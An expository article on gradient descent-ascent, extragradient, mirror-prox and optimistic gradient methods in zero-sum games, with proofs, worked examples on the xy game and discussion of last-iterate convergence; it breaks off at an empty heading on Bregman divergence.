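# Extragradient and optimistic mirror descent in zero-sum games: last-iterate convergence and the open case of stochastic games

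## Why simultaneous gradient play circles the equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Examples include two-player poker and the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces fake images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. John von Neumann's work in the 1920s gave good play in such games a precise meaning, but it can be surprisingly hard to learn. If each player keeps adjusting its strategy along its own gradient, the strategies tend to circle the solution and often drift away from it. The extragradient method and optimistic mirror descent address this with little extra computation by replacing the current gradient with an estimate of the next one. Without such a correction, the problem occurs even in a very small game.

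### Games, equilibria and the operator F

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player pays the second one unit; if they differ, the second pays the first. A player who always shows heads loses to an opponent who notices, so the players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. For a player with n actions, these distributions form the simplex, the set of vectors with n non-negative entries that sum to one. If x and y are the first and second players' mixed strategies and A is the matrix of payments from the first player to the second, the first player expects to pay f(x, y) = x·Ay. The first player wants to minimise f, and the second wants to maximise it.

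A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair (x*, y*) such that, for all x and y,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*).

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing alone. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) starts from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees such a pair for every payoff matrix. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin.

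Away from equilibrium one needs a measure of how wrong a pair of strategies is. The duality gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by best-responding to each other,

gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y),

and it is zero exactly at a saddle point. If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, the expected payment in matching pennies is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and the gap is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|. Two players who both always show heads have a gap of 2, all of it belonging to the one who is losing. On unbounded strategy sets the gap can be infinite. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, therefore compare only against strategies within a ball around the solution, or else measure the size of the gradient.

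The theory treats both players at once. Stack the strategies into z = (x, y) and define the operator

F(z) = (gradient of f in x, minus the gradient of f in y).

The minus sign turns the maximiser into a minimiser, so −F(z) is the direction both players want to move in. Suppose f is convex in x for each fixed y and concave in y for each fixed x, as x·Ay is, being linear in each. Then F is monotone, meaning that the inner product of F(z) − F(w) with z − w is never negative. The proof adds four tangent-line inequalities, two from convexity and two from concavity; the values of f cancel, leaving the monotonicity inequality. If z* is a saddle point, it follows that the inner product of F(z) with z − z* is never negative, so the players' joint direction of movement never points away from the equilibrium. It can, however, be perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, which is what leads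 to circling.

F is Lipschitz with constant L if ‖F(z) − F(w)‖ ≤ L‖z − w‖ for all z and w, which limits how fast the gradients can change. For a matrix game, L is the largest singular value of A. Safe step sizes are usually some fraction of 1/L. A gradient step can carry a mixed strategy off the simplex, so the player projects it back to the nearest probability distribution. To do this, the player subtracts the same constant from every entry and sets any negative results to zero, with the constant chosen so that the final entries sum to one. For example, (0.9, 0.3) becomes (0.8, 0.2), and (1.2, 0.1) becomes (1, 0).

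### Gradient descent-ascent on xy

Put x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1 in matching pennies and the payment is simply f(x, y) = xy, with the equilibrium at the origin. Drop the bounds on x and y for now. The gradient in x is y and the gradient in y is x, so F(x, y) = (y, −x). In gradient descent-ascent (GDA) both players step at once with some step size η:

new x = x − ηy, new y = y + ηx.

When we square the two updated coordinates and add them, the cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, so the new squared distance from the equilibrium at the origin is (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), whatever the starting point.

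With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1.00499. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, starts from (1, 1), at distance 1.414, and reaches distance 3.825 after 200 steps. After 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it. One lap around the origin takes roughly 2π/η steps and multiplies the distance by about e^(πη), an increase of 37% at η = 0.1 and 3% at η = 0.01. The growth vanishes only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, note that the continuous-time flow conserves x² + y², so its path is a circle that never gets closer to the equilibrium. Discrete steps move outward because each one follows the tangent of the circle and lands slightly outside it.

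The same thing happens in any game f(x, y) = x·My, where M is a non-zero matrix. There F(z) = Kz, where K has M in its upper right block, −Mᵀ in its lower left block, and zeros elsewhere. K is skew-symmetric (its transpose is its negative), so the inner product of z with Kz is zero for every z. The monotonicity inequality therefore holds with equality everywhere, and the players always move at a right angle to the line joining them to the origin.

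In a general smooth game, the matrix of derivatives of F is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part. The symmetric part comes from each player's own curvature and pulls the iterates inwards when f is convex-concave. The skew-symmetric part comes from the interaction between the players and rotates the iterates. Intuitions from ordinary gradient descent mislead here because a single function to be minimised has a symmetric second-derivative matrix, which produces no rotation. Adding curvature to the toy game gives f = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y². One GDA step then multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by (1 − ημ)² + η², which is below one exactly when η < 2μ/(1 + μ²). GDA therefore converges for any positive μ if the step size is small enough, but the range of step sizes that work shrinks to nothing as μ goes to zero.

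Shugart and Altschuler prove that GDA can converge on xy only if the step sizes vary over time, are sometimes negative, and differ between the players. Having the players take turns is not enough, since alternating GDA stays bounded but cycles. One schedule that does work has x step by h while y steps by −h, then swaps the signs. Each such pair of steps multiplies both coordinates by 1 − h², and the iterates converge. The claim that GDA diverges is therefore strictly about ordinary step sizes. But this schedule is a poor description of two competitors learning, because each would have to move against its own interest every other round, in alternation with the opponent.

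### Regularised learning cycles too

Restoring the bounds on x and y stops the iterates from diverging to infinity, but they still fail to settle. Replacing the Euclidean gradients does not fix this either. The standard algorithms for repeated games come with a guarantee on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned with the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, against the same opponent moves. Under a no-regret algorithm, average regret tends to zero against any opponent. Many of these algorithms "follow the regularised leader". The player adds up what each action would have earned so far, then plays the mixed strategy that maximises this cumulative score minus a penalty that discourages extreme strategies. With an entropy penalty, this is multiplicative weights, where the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its score.

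In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied two such players facing each other in continuous time. They showed that if the game has an interior equilibrium, one that puts positive probability on every action, then almost every trajectory is recurrent. Such a trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, so it does not converge.

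The proof combines two facts. First, the flow preserves volume in the space of the players' scores, because how much an action earns depends on the opponent's mixture and not on one's own. A ball of starting points therefore can't shrink to a single point. Second, the flow has a constant of motion. For multiplicative weights it is, up to an additive constant, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the current strategies, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Its rate of change is the sum over the two players of what each earns now minus what its equilibrium strategy would earn against the current opponent. The current earnings cancel because the game is zero-sum, and the other two terms cancel because an interior equilibrium strategy earns its player the value of the game against any opposing strategy. The constant of motion keeps the differences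 between scores bounded, so Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The circle around the origin in the xy game is the simplest example.

Without an interior equilibrium, play drops the actions that no equilibrium uses and then wanders among the remaining strategies. It converges if the only equilibrium is a single pure action for each player. Throughout, the players' average regret falls like 1/t, faster than the worst-case rate in discrete time. These algorithms are usually judged by regret, but low regret doesn't show whether play converges or cycles forever.

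With discrete steps, play again drifts away from the equilibrium instead of circling it. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, cite earlier proofs that the divergence from a fully mixed equilibrium strictly increases under discrete multiplicative weights. They add that the motion is chaotic, with tiny differences in starting scores growing exponentially. Garrido-Merchán works through an example in rock-paper-scissors with step size 0.1 and slightly uneven starting strategies. Over 2,000 steps, the summed divergence from the equilibrium grows from 0.0362 to 1.202 and the first player's probability of rock falls from 0.4 to 0.138, although the time average of the run still converges.

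### Why the averages converge anyway

That last fact holds quite generally, and the argument is short. Let the players produce strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T with total regrets R_x and R_y. By definition R_x is the sum of f(x_t, y_t) minus the smallest value, over fixed x, of the sum of f(x, y_t). R_y is the largest value, over fixed y, of the sum of f(x_t, y), minus the sum of f(x_t, y_t). Add the two. The realised payments cancel, leaving

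R_x + R_y = max over y of Σ f(x_t, y) − min over x of Σ f(x, y_t).

Divide by T. This is nearly the duality gap of the averages x̄ and ȳ, except that the averaging happens outside f and not inside it. Convexity in x gives f(x̄, y) ≤ (1/T) Σ f(x_t, y), and concavity in y gives f(x, ȳ) ≥ (1/T) Σ f(x, y_t). Both are Jensen's inequality. Hence

gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (R_x + R_y)/T.

*Parameter-free Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) gives this bound, under the name "Folk Theorem", for compact convex strategy sets. The proof needs f to be convex-concave to go from an average of payoffs to the payoff of an average. Bounding the regrets usually requires convexity too, because that proof replaces f by its tangent. For example, in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), projected gradient descent started at zero with step α/√T has regret at most ½(‖u‖²/α + αG²)√T against a fixed strategy u, where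 G is the length of the largest gradient. When both players learn this way on bounded sets, the gap of the averages shrinks at least as fast as a constant over √T.

The bound on the gradients matters, as the xy game on the whole plane shows. Summing the GDA updates gives Σx_t = (y_T − y₀)/η and Σy_t = (x₀ − x_T)/η, so the average lies at distance ‖z_T − z₀‖/(ηT) from the equilibrium. In continuous time the numerator never exceeds the diameter of the circle, so the average converges like 1/T. With a fixed η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the average is about 1.45 times as far from the equilibrium as the starting point, and it moves farther away as T increases because the spiral grows exponentially and the denominator only linearly. Setting η = 1/√T limits this growth to a factor of at most √e ≈ 1.65 over the whole run, so the average's distance from the equilibrium is at most 2.65/√T times the starting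 distance.

### Why one may want the last iterate

The average strategies are enough if the goal is only to compute the equilibrium of a matrix game. The first reason to study the last iterate, the strategy pair the players hold at the end of the run, is that the average may not show what the players actually do. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, point out that only last-iterate convergence describes the trajectory, which matters when the algorithm is a model of behaviour. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

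Fictitious play, an old learning rule in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies, has the same defect to a greater degree. In Garrido-Merchán's run on matching pennies, both players' frequencies of heads are within 0.0025 of one half after 20,000 steps. But at every step each player chooses one side of the coin with certainty, so an opponent who knew that side could win every time. The final checkpoint of such a run is therefore the wrong strategy to deploy. A possible compromise is the best iterate, the visited strategy pair with the smallest gap, but finding it requires computing best responses during the run to measure the gap.

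Averaging is also dubious when the strategies are neural networks. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector but not the function it computes, and averaging the old and new weights generally gives a network that computes a different function. Shugart and Altschuler call averaged GAN iterates "nonsensical models". That is probably too strong empirically, since Cheung and Piliouras mention that time-averaging seems to work well in practice across a wide range of GAN architectures. But Golowich and colleagues note that few if any guarantees exist for the averages in GAN training, where f is not convex-concave, while the last iterates typically perform reasonably well.

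The step that uses Jensen's inequality can fail badly when the objective is not convex. Suppose the x player minimizes −x² on the interval from −1 to 1. Both endpoints are optimal, so a player who alternates between them has no regret, but the average strategy is 0, the worst point in the interval. The player can avoid this by drawing one of its past strategies at random instead of averaging their parameters, but then it has to store them all. The averaging argument fails at the same step in stochastic games, where the players' objectives are not convex-concave in their policies.

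## The extragradient method

Averaging leaves the players' own strategies circling, so making them converge requires changing the step. Korpelevich (1976) did this in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*, while working on linear programming and matrix games. Both problems come down to finding a saddle point of a function that is linear in x and linear in y. In a linear programme, x holds the quantities to choose and y holds a price for each constraint. The gradient method fails on such functions, as it does on xy. Earlier researchers had modified the function so that it kept its saddle point but became stable. Korpelevich instead modified the method, building on an older idea that a gradient process becomes more stable if it responds to extrapolated prices.

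### One step of the method

An iteration of the extragradient method (EG) starts from the current pair z = (x, y) and computes two points:

trial point: z̃ = P(z − ηF(z)),

new point: z⁺ = P(z − ηF(z̃)).

P is the projection onto the allowed strategies, and it does nothing when there are no constraints. The players take a GDA step from z to z̃, evaluate the gradients at z̃, and use those gradients to take a step from z. The second step has to start from z because starting it from z̃ would amount to two ordinary GDA steps.

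Suppose f = xy, η = 0.1 and the method starts from (1, 1), at distance 1.414 from the equilibrium. The trial step, like a GDA step, moves outwards, to (0.9, 1.1) at distance 1.421. F at this point is (1.1, −0.9), so the real step from (1, 1) lands on (0.89, 1.09), at distance 1.407. The real step moves slightly inwards because F changes direction between the starting point and the trial point.

For any starting point the two steps combine into

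new x = (1 − η²)x − ηy, new y = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. The distance itself is multiplied by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below one for every η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance after 1,000 steps is about 0.7% of its starting value, whereas GDA would have increased it about 145-fold.

The factor is smallest at η = 1/√2, where each step removes a quarter of the squared distance. The distance then falls to 1% of its initial value in about 32 steps, compared with about 926 at η = 0.1. At η = 1 the iterates circle again, and for larger η they diverge. Korpelevich's general theorem has the same threshold. If f is convex-concave, F is L-Lipschitz and a saddle point exists, EG converges to a saddle point for every η between 0 and 1/L. She also proved that the convergence is geometric in linear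 programmes and matrix games with a unique saddle point.

She also noted that the method has no advantage for minimising a convex function. Plain gradient descent already converges there with step sizes up to 2/L.

### The implicit step behind it

One way to understand EG is to compare it with the proximal point method, an older algorithm whose step is

z⁺ = z − ηF(z⁺).

The equation uses the gradient at z⁺, so it defines z⁺ only implicitly. Solving it means finding the saddle point of a modified game that penalizes each player by the squared distance it moves from its current strategy, divided by 2η.

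This step never moves away from a saddle point z*. To see why, rearrange it as z = z⁺ + ηF(z⁺), subtract z* and square, writing ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product:

‖z − z*‖² = ‖z⁺ − z*‖² + 2η⟨F(z⁺), z⁺ − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z⁺)‖².

In an unconstrained convex-concave game, the last two terms are nonnegative, so z⁺ is at least as close to z* as z was, for any positive η. On xy, the inner product is zero and ‖F(z⁺)‖ = ‖z⁺‖, so the implicit step divides the squared distance to the origin by exactly 1 + η². GDA multiplies it by the same factor, because a GDA step from z⁺ with step size −η leads back to z. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) states the general result for f = x·By with B square and invertible. Each implicit step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1/(1 + η²λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of BᵀB.

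The drawback is that every step requires solving a new game. EG avoids this by guessing. Put z in place of the unknown z⁺ on the right-hand side of the implicit equation, and the result is z − ηF(z), the GDA step. Put that point in instead, and the result is the EG step. On xy, the exact implicit step is

new x = (x − ηy)/(1 + η²) = x − ηy − η²x + η³y + …

GDA matches the implicit step up to the term in η, and EG matches it up to the term in η². Mokhtari and colleagues prove that for smooth functions in general, convex-concave or not, the difference between an EG step and an implicit step vanishes faster than η² as η shrinks. At η = 0.1 on xy, EG multiplies the squared distance by 0.990100 and the implicit step by 0.990099. A third substitution would lower the factor only to 0.9899 and require 50% more gradient evaluations than EG.

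If F is monotone, two runs of the proximal point method from different starting points never move farther apart. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2022), in *Extragradient Method*, prove that EG lacks this property, because for every step size up to 1/L there is a monotone, L-Lipschitz F and a pair of points that one EG step pushes apart. EG steps do approach the solution, but this needs a separate proof.

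### Variational inequalities and the Minty condition

The proof needs a definition of a solution that also covers constraints. Someone who minimises the function x on the interval from 0 to 1 should choose 0, although the gradient there is 1 and not zero. A point z* solves the variational inequality for F if

⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every allowed z.

This means that no allowed move away from z* gives a first-order gain. Without constraints, the condition reduces to F(z*) = 0. For a convex-concave f, the solutions are exactly the saddle points. Korpelevich observed that her proof used no other property of saddle points, so EG solves any variational inequality with a monotone, Lipschitz F on a closed convex set, provided a solution exists. This includes finding equilibria of n-player games when the players' stacked gradients form a monotone operator.

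The Minty condition looks almost the same, but evaluates F at z instead of at z*. It requires a point z* such that

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every allowed z.

*Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2023) calls such a z* a "Minty solution". The Minty condition restricts F everywhere, whereas the variational inequality restricts it only at z*. If F is monotone, every solution of the variational inequality is a Minty solution. In particular, every saddle point of a convex-concave game is a Minty solution.

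*Golden Ratio Algorithms for Variational Inequalities* (2018) notes that, without monotonicity, every Minty solution still solves the variational inequality if F is continuous, but a solution of the variational inequality need not be a Minty solution. For example, if F(z) = −z on the real line, the point 0 solves the variational inequality. It is not a Minty solution, because F(z)·z = −z² is negative at every other point, so every gradient step from those points moves away from 0.

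The Minty condition can also hold when F is not monotone. For example, the function ½ ln(1 + x²) has gradient x/(1 + x²), which shrinks once x exceeds 1, so the gradient isn't monotone and the function isn't convex. But the gradient always has the same sign as x, so a descent step always heads towards the minimum at 0. *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) lists "coherence" and "variational stability" as other names for the condition, and Gorbunov and colleagues call the unconstrained version "star-monotone".

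### The descent inequality

Suppose there are no constraints, F is L-Lipschitz and z* satisfies the Minty condition. The new point is z⁺ = z − ηF(z̃), so expanding the square gives

‖z⁺ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z̃), z − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z̃)‖².

The inner product mixes F at the trial point with a vector that starts from z. Since z = z̃ + ηF(z), one can replace z − z* by (z̃ − z*) + ηF(z):

‖z⁺ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z̃), z̃ − z*⟩ − 2η²⟨F(z̃), F(z)⟩ + η²‖F(z̃)‖².

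Completing the square turns the last two terms into η²‖F(z̃) − F(z)‖² − η²‖F(z)‖². The Lipschitz property bounds the first of these by η²L²‖z̃ − z‖². The other, η²‖F(z)‖², is exactly ‖z̃ − z‖², the squared length of the trial step. Hence

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z̃), z̃ − z*⟩ − (1 − η²L²)‖z̃ − z‖².

By the Minty condition at z̃, the inner product is non-negative, so dropping that term leaves a valid bound:

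‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − (1 − η²L²)‖z̃ − z‖².

For η < 1/L, every step reduces the squared distance to z* by at least 1 − η²L² times the squared length of the trial step. The same expansion for GDA ends in +η²‖F(z)‖², which moves the iterates away from z* when the inner product is zero. EG has this term with a minus sign, plus a Lipschitz correction that is small when η is small. On xy every inequality in the proof is an equality, which recovers the factor 1 − η² + η⁴.

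The proof uses the structure of the game only to show that ⟨F(z̃), z̃ − z*⟩ is nonnegative. The other steps need only algebra and the Lipschitz property. The proof therefore also applies to games that are not convex-concave, provided they satisfy the Minty condition. It fails if this inner product can be negative, as happens in some stochastic games.

Summing the inequality over all steps proves convergence. The squared lengths of the trial steps sum to at most ‖z₀ − z*‖²/(1 − η²L²), so the trial steps shrink to zero, and so does F(z). After T steps, the shortest trial step has a squared length of at most 1/T times that bound. This guarantees a rate for the best iterate, but proving one for the last iterate takes more work.

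The iterates also stay bounded, so a subsequence converges to some point ẑ with F(ẑ) = 0. In a convex-concave game ẑ is a saddle point, so the descent inequality applies to ẑ. The distance from the iterates to ẑ therefore never increases, and it tends to zero along the subsequence, so the whole sequence converges to ẑ.

With the Minty condition alone, this final step can fail, because ẑ may solve the variational inequality without being a Minty solution. Every limit point is still a solution, but if there are several solutions, the argument doesn't prove that the iterates converge to one of them. *Golden Ratio Algorithms* reaches the same weaker conclusion for a different algorithm. Gorbunov and colleagues obtain a rate in this setting by making the real step at most half as long as the trial step. The expected squared length of F at a trial point picked at random from the run then falls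 like 1/T.

The same inequality holds with projections. Korpelevich proved it in this form, and the proof also uses the fact that the angle at the projection P(u) between u and any feasible point is at least 90 degrees. *Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2024) carries out the projected proof assuming only that a Minty solution exists. The proof uses L only to bound the change in F between z and z̃, so a local estimate of L is enough. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) uses such estimates to set the step size without knowing L in advance.

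### Mirror-prox

Euclidean distance is not always the best measure for probability distributions. In 2004 Nemirovski, in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities*, generalised EG to other distances, and the resulting algorithm goes by the name mirror-prox. One chooses a strongly convex function ω and measures the divergence from z to u by how far ω(u) lies above the tangent to ω at z:

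D(u, z) = ω(u) − ω(z) − ⟨∇ω(z), u − z⟩.

The trial point z̃ is the feasible u that minimises η⟨F(z), u⟩ + D(u, z). The new point minimises the same expression with F(z̃) in place of F(z); the divergence is still measured from z. With ω(u) = ½‖u‖², this is Korpelevich's method. With ω(u) = Σ uᵢ ln uᵢ, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and both steps are multiplicative-weights updates, which need no projection.

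Nemirovski derived the method from the implicit step. If η ≤ α/(√2 L), where α is the strong convexity constant of ω, each substitution into the implicit equation reduces the distance between any two guesses by a factor of at least √2. The guesses therefore converge geometrically to the solution, and he showed that two substitutions per step are enough for the rate below.

The rate concerns averages, and in the Euclidean case without constraints it follows from the proof above. Go back to the line that still contains the inner product and replace z* by an arbitrary point u = (x′, y′), which is legitimate because that line doesn't use the Minty condition. Summing over T steps, the squared distances cancel in succession and leave

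Σ⟨F(z̃ₜ), z̃ₜ − u⟩ ≤ ‖z₀ − u‖²/(2η).

Because f is convex-concave, each inner product is at least f(x̃ₜ, y′) − f(x′, ỹₜ). Jensen's inequality then gives, for the averages x̄ and ȳ of the trial points,

f(x̄, y′) − f(x′, ȳ) ≤ ‖z₀ − u‖²/(2ηT).

The same bound holds with projections. On a bounded set, the maximum of the left-hand side over u is the duality gap, so the gap falls like 1/T, compared with only 1/√T from the general argument for projected gradient play. This improvement depends on F changing gradually. If F is only bounded, Nemirovski's rate is again 1/√T.

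Nemirovski's general bound on the gap is √2 ΘL/(αT), where Θ is the largest divergence from the starting point to any allowed point. In a matrix game with 1,000 actions per player, payments between −1 and 1, and uniform starting strategies, the entropy choice gives α = 1, L ≤ 1 and Θ = 2 ln 1000 ≈ 13.8, so the gap is at most about 20/T. In the Euclidean version, Θ is about 1, but L is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. This can be as large as 1,000, which gives a bound of about 1,400/T. Nemirovski reports encouraging tests on sparse matrix games with up to 20,000 actions per player.

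On unbounded sets Θ is infinite, so this bound gives no guarantee. In *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019) prove that the iterates of EG stay in a bounded region and use this to recover the 1/T rate for their averages.

### What the trial step costs, and what it asks of two players

EG evaluates F twice per iteration, so T steps require 2T gradient evaluations and, if there are constraints, 2T projections. When one computer holds the whole game, this is a modest amount of extra computation in return for convergence. It is harder to run EG with two separate players, because the x player's real step uses the gradient in x at (x̃, ỹ), which depends on the opponent's trial strategy. A player who learns its gradients only by playing cannot compute this one privately. As Cai and colleagues point out, both players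 have to play the trial strategies as well.

Each step of EG takes two rounds of play. In the first, both players use their current strategies and observe their gradients. In the second, they use their trial strategies and observe their gradients again. Neither player has to see the other's strategy or payoffs, because in a matrix game a player's gradient is the expected payoff of each of its own actions. But the players have to agree on which rounds are trial rounds.

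Suppose only the x player extrapolates in the xy game, trying x̃ = x − ηy while the y player stays at y. The x player's gradient is still y, so its actual update also lands on x̃. The y player then responds to x̃ and moves to y + ηx̃. These updates are exactly GDA with the players taking turns, which stays bounded but cycles.

An uncooperative opponent can do more damage, making EG's regret grow linearly. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (2020) gives an example with the payment xy on the interval from −1 to 1, where the x player runs EG from x = 0. The opponent plays y = 1 in every ordinary round and y = 0 in every trial round. In the ordinary round, the x player observes gradient 1 and chooses the trial strategy −η. In the trial round, it observes gradient 0, so its real step leaves it at 0 and the cycle repeats. The x player never earns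 anything, although always playing −1 would have earned one unit in every second round. Its regret after T rounds is therefore about T/2, so EG, played this way, is not a no-regret algorithm.

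## Optimistic gradient and optimistic mirror descent

EG uses its first gradient only to find the trial point, so a rough substitute may do. After the first step the players already have one, the gradient they computed at the previous trial point. Popov (1980), in *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points*, made this replacement in a paper submitted two years after Korpelevich's appeared:

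z̃_k = z_k − ηF(z̃_{k−1}), z_{k+1} = z_k − ηF(z̃_k).

Each step now needs only one new gradient, F(z̃_k). The points z_k can also be eliminated. The next trial point is z̃_{k+1} = z_{k+1} − ηF(z̃_k) = z_k − 2ηF(z̃_k), and the first equation gives z_k = z̃_k + ηF(z̃_{k−1}). Substitute this and drop the tildes:

z_{k+1} = z_k − 2ηF(z_k) + ηF(z_{k−1}).

This is the optimistic gradient method (OG). The players now evaluate their gradients at the points z_k, so the z_k are also the strategies they play.

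Mokhtari and colleagues show that OG, like EG, approximates the implicit step. The implicit step uses F(z_{k+1}), which is not yet known at step k. OG estimates it by adding the last change in F to F(z_k), which gives 2F(z_k) − F(z_{k−1}).

The literature uses these names loosely. In *On the Convergence of Single-Call Stochastic Extra-Gradient Methods*, Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2019) compare several versions of EG that use one gradient per iteration. These versions are identical when there are no constraints and the step size is constant, but they differ when projections are added. They also warn that "optimistic" sometimes means EG itself. For example, the algorithm in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) takes a true extragradient step.

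### What OG does on xy

Suppose η = 0.1 again and the method starts from (1, 1), using that point as the previous iterate too. The first step is an ordinary GDA step to (0.9, 1.1), and the distance from the equilibrium rises from 1.414 to 1.421. The second step reaches (0.78, 1.18), at distance 1.4145, and the third reaches (0.654, 1.246), at distance 1.407. From then on the path spirals inwards.

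To get the exact rate, write the pair as one complex number w = x + iy. F(x, y) = (y, −x) then becomes −iw, and OG becomes

w_{k+1} = (1 + 2iη)w_k − iηw_{k−1}.

Trying w_k = λ^k gives λ² − (1 + 2iη)λ + iη = 0. The terms in iη cancel under the square root, so the roots are

λ = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4η²)) + iη.

For η up to 1/2 the square root is real, and the larger root has squared modulus

|λ|² = ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²)).

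With η = 0.1 this is 0.98990, so the distance falls to about 0.6% of its starting value in 1,000 steps. EG reaches 0.7% in the same number of steps but computes 2,000 gradients. The other root has modulus about 0.1, so its contribution becomes negligible within a few steps.

At η = 1/2 the two roots merge and the squared distance roughly halves at each step. If its first two iterates are equal, OG needs 22 gradients to bring the distance below 1% of its initial value, against about 64 for EG at its own best step size. For larger η the squared modulus of the larger root is 2η² + η√(4η² − 1), which reaches one at η = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, so OG converges only for step sizes below this value. EG converges for step sizes below 1, so OG needs fewer gradients but works over a narrower range of step sizes.

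*Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) extends the calculation to f = x·Ay for any matrix A. The singular value decomposition splits such a game into separate copies of xy, each multiplied by a singular value σ. Each copy behaves like xy with step size ησ, so the largest singular value limits the step size and the smallest non-zero one determines the speed of convergence. When η is small, a copy whose singular value is ten times smaller converges about a hundred times more slowly. Components with σ = 0 never change, so each player ends at the projection of its starting strategy onto its set of equilibrium strategies.

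### The descent inequality with an old gradient

For general games, go back to Popov's two-line form and expand the squared distance as for EG. Under the Minty condition the result is

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² ≤ ‖z_k − z*‖² − ‖z̃_k − z_k‖² + E_k, where E_k = η²‖F(z̃_k) − F(z̃_{k−1})‖².

In EG the last term compares F at z̃ and z, so the length of the trial step bounds it. Here it compares two successive trial points, which may lie farther apart, and the distance to z* can go up for a while, as it did on xy. But z̃_k − z̃_{k−1} is the trial step z̃_k − z_k minus η(F(z̃_{k−1}) − F(z̃_{k−2})), so the Lipschitz property gives

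E_k ≤ 2η²L²(‖z̃_k − z_k‖² + E_{k−1}).

Adding E_k to both sides of the first inequality and using this bound twice gives

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² + E_k ≤ ‖z_k − z*‖² + E_{k−1} − (1 − 4η²L²)(‖z̃_k − z_k‖² + E_{k−1}).

For η < 1/(2L), the squared distance plus the last prediction error therefore never increases, and the trial steps shrink to zero. In a convex-concave game, the iterates then converge to a saddle point by the same argument as for EG. Popov proved convergence for convex-concave functions, but without a rate. Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel (2022) proved a rate for the last iterate in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*. As with EG, the proof fails if ⟨F(z̃), z̃ − z*⟩ can be negative.

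### Predictable sequences

The same update also arose in online learning, where a learner picks a strategy each round, then sees a loss vector that an arbitrary opponent may have chosen, and tries to keep its regret low. Against the worst opponent, regret over T rounds has to grow like √T. But many loss sequences are easier, and *Online Optimization with Gradual Variations* (2012) gives an algorithm whose regret scales with the square root of how much successive losses differ.

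Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, generalised this to any guess M_t about the next loss ℓ_t. Their algorithms are "optimistic" in that they compute the next move as if the guess were correct. Regret then grows with the size of the prediction errors, as √(Σ‖ℓ_t − M_t‖²). The guess can be the last loss or the average of all past losses. For seasonal data, such as stocks that tend to rise in January, it can be the loss from the same point in the last cycle. If the guesses are poor, the bound is at most about twice the ordinary one.

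Such guesses work well against an opponent who is also learning with small steps, because its strategy changes little from round to round. For this reason, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues applied the method to GANs in *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017). In their first example, a generator must learn the mean v of a normal distribution by shifting noise by θ, against a linear discriminator with weights w. The expected payoff is ⟨w, v − θ⟩, which is the xy game with its equilibrium moved to θ = v, w = 0. With v = (3, 4), plain gradient play cycled around v, while OG converged to it. They also proved that OG's last iterate gets within any chosen distance of equilibrium in games of the form x·Ay, but their proof required smaller steps for smaller distances. *Interaction Matters* (2018) removed this requirement when A is square and invertible.

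### Bregman divergence and the two-line update

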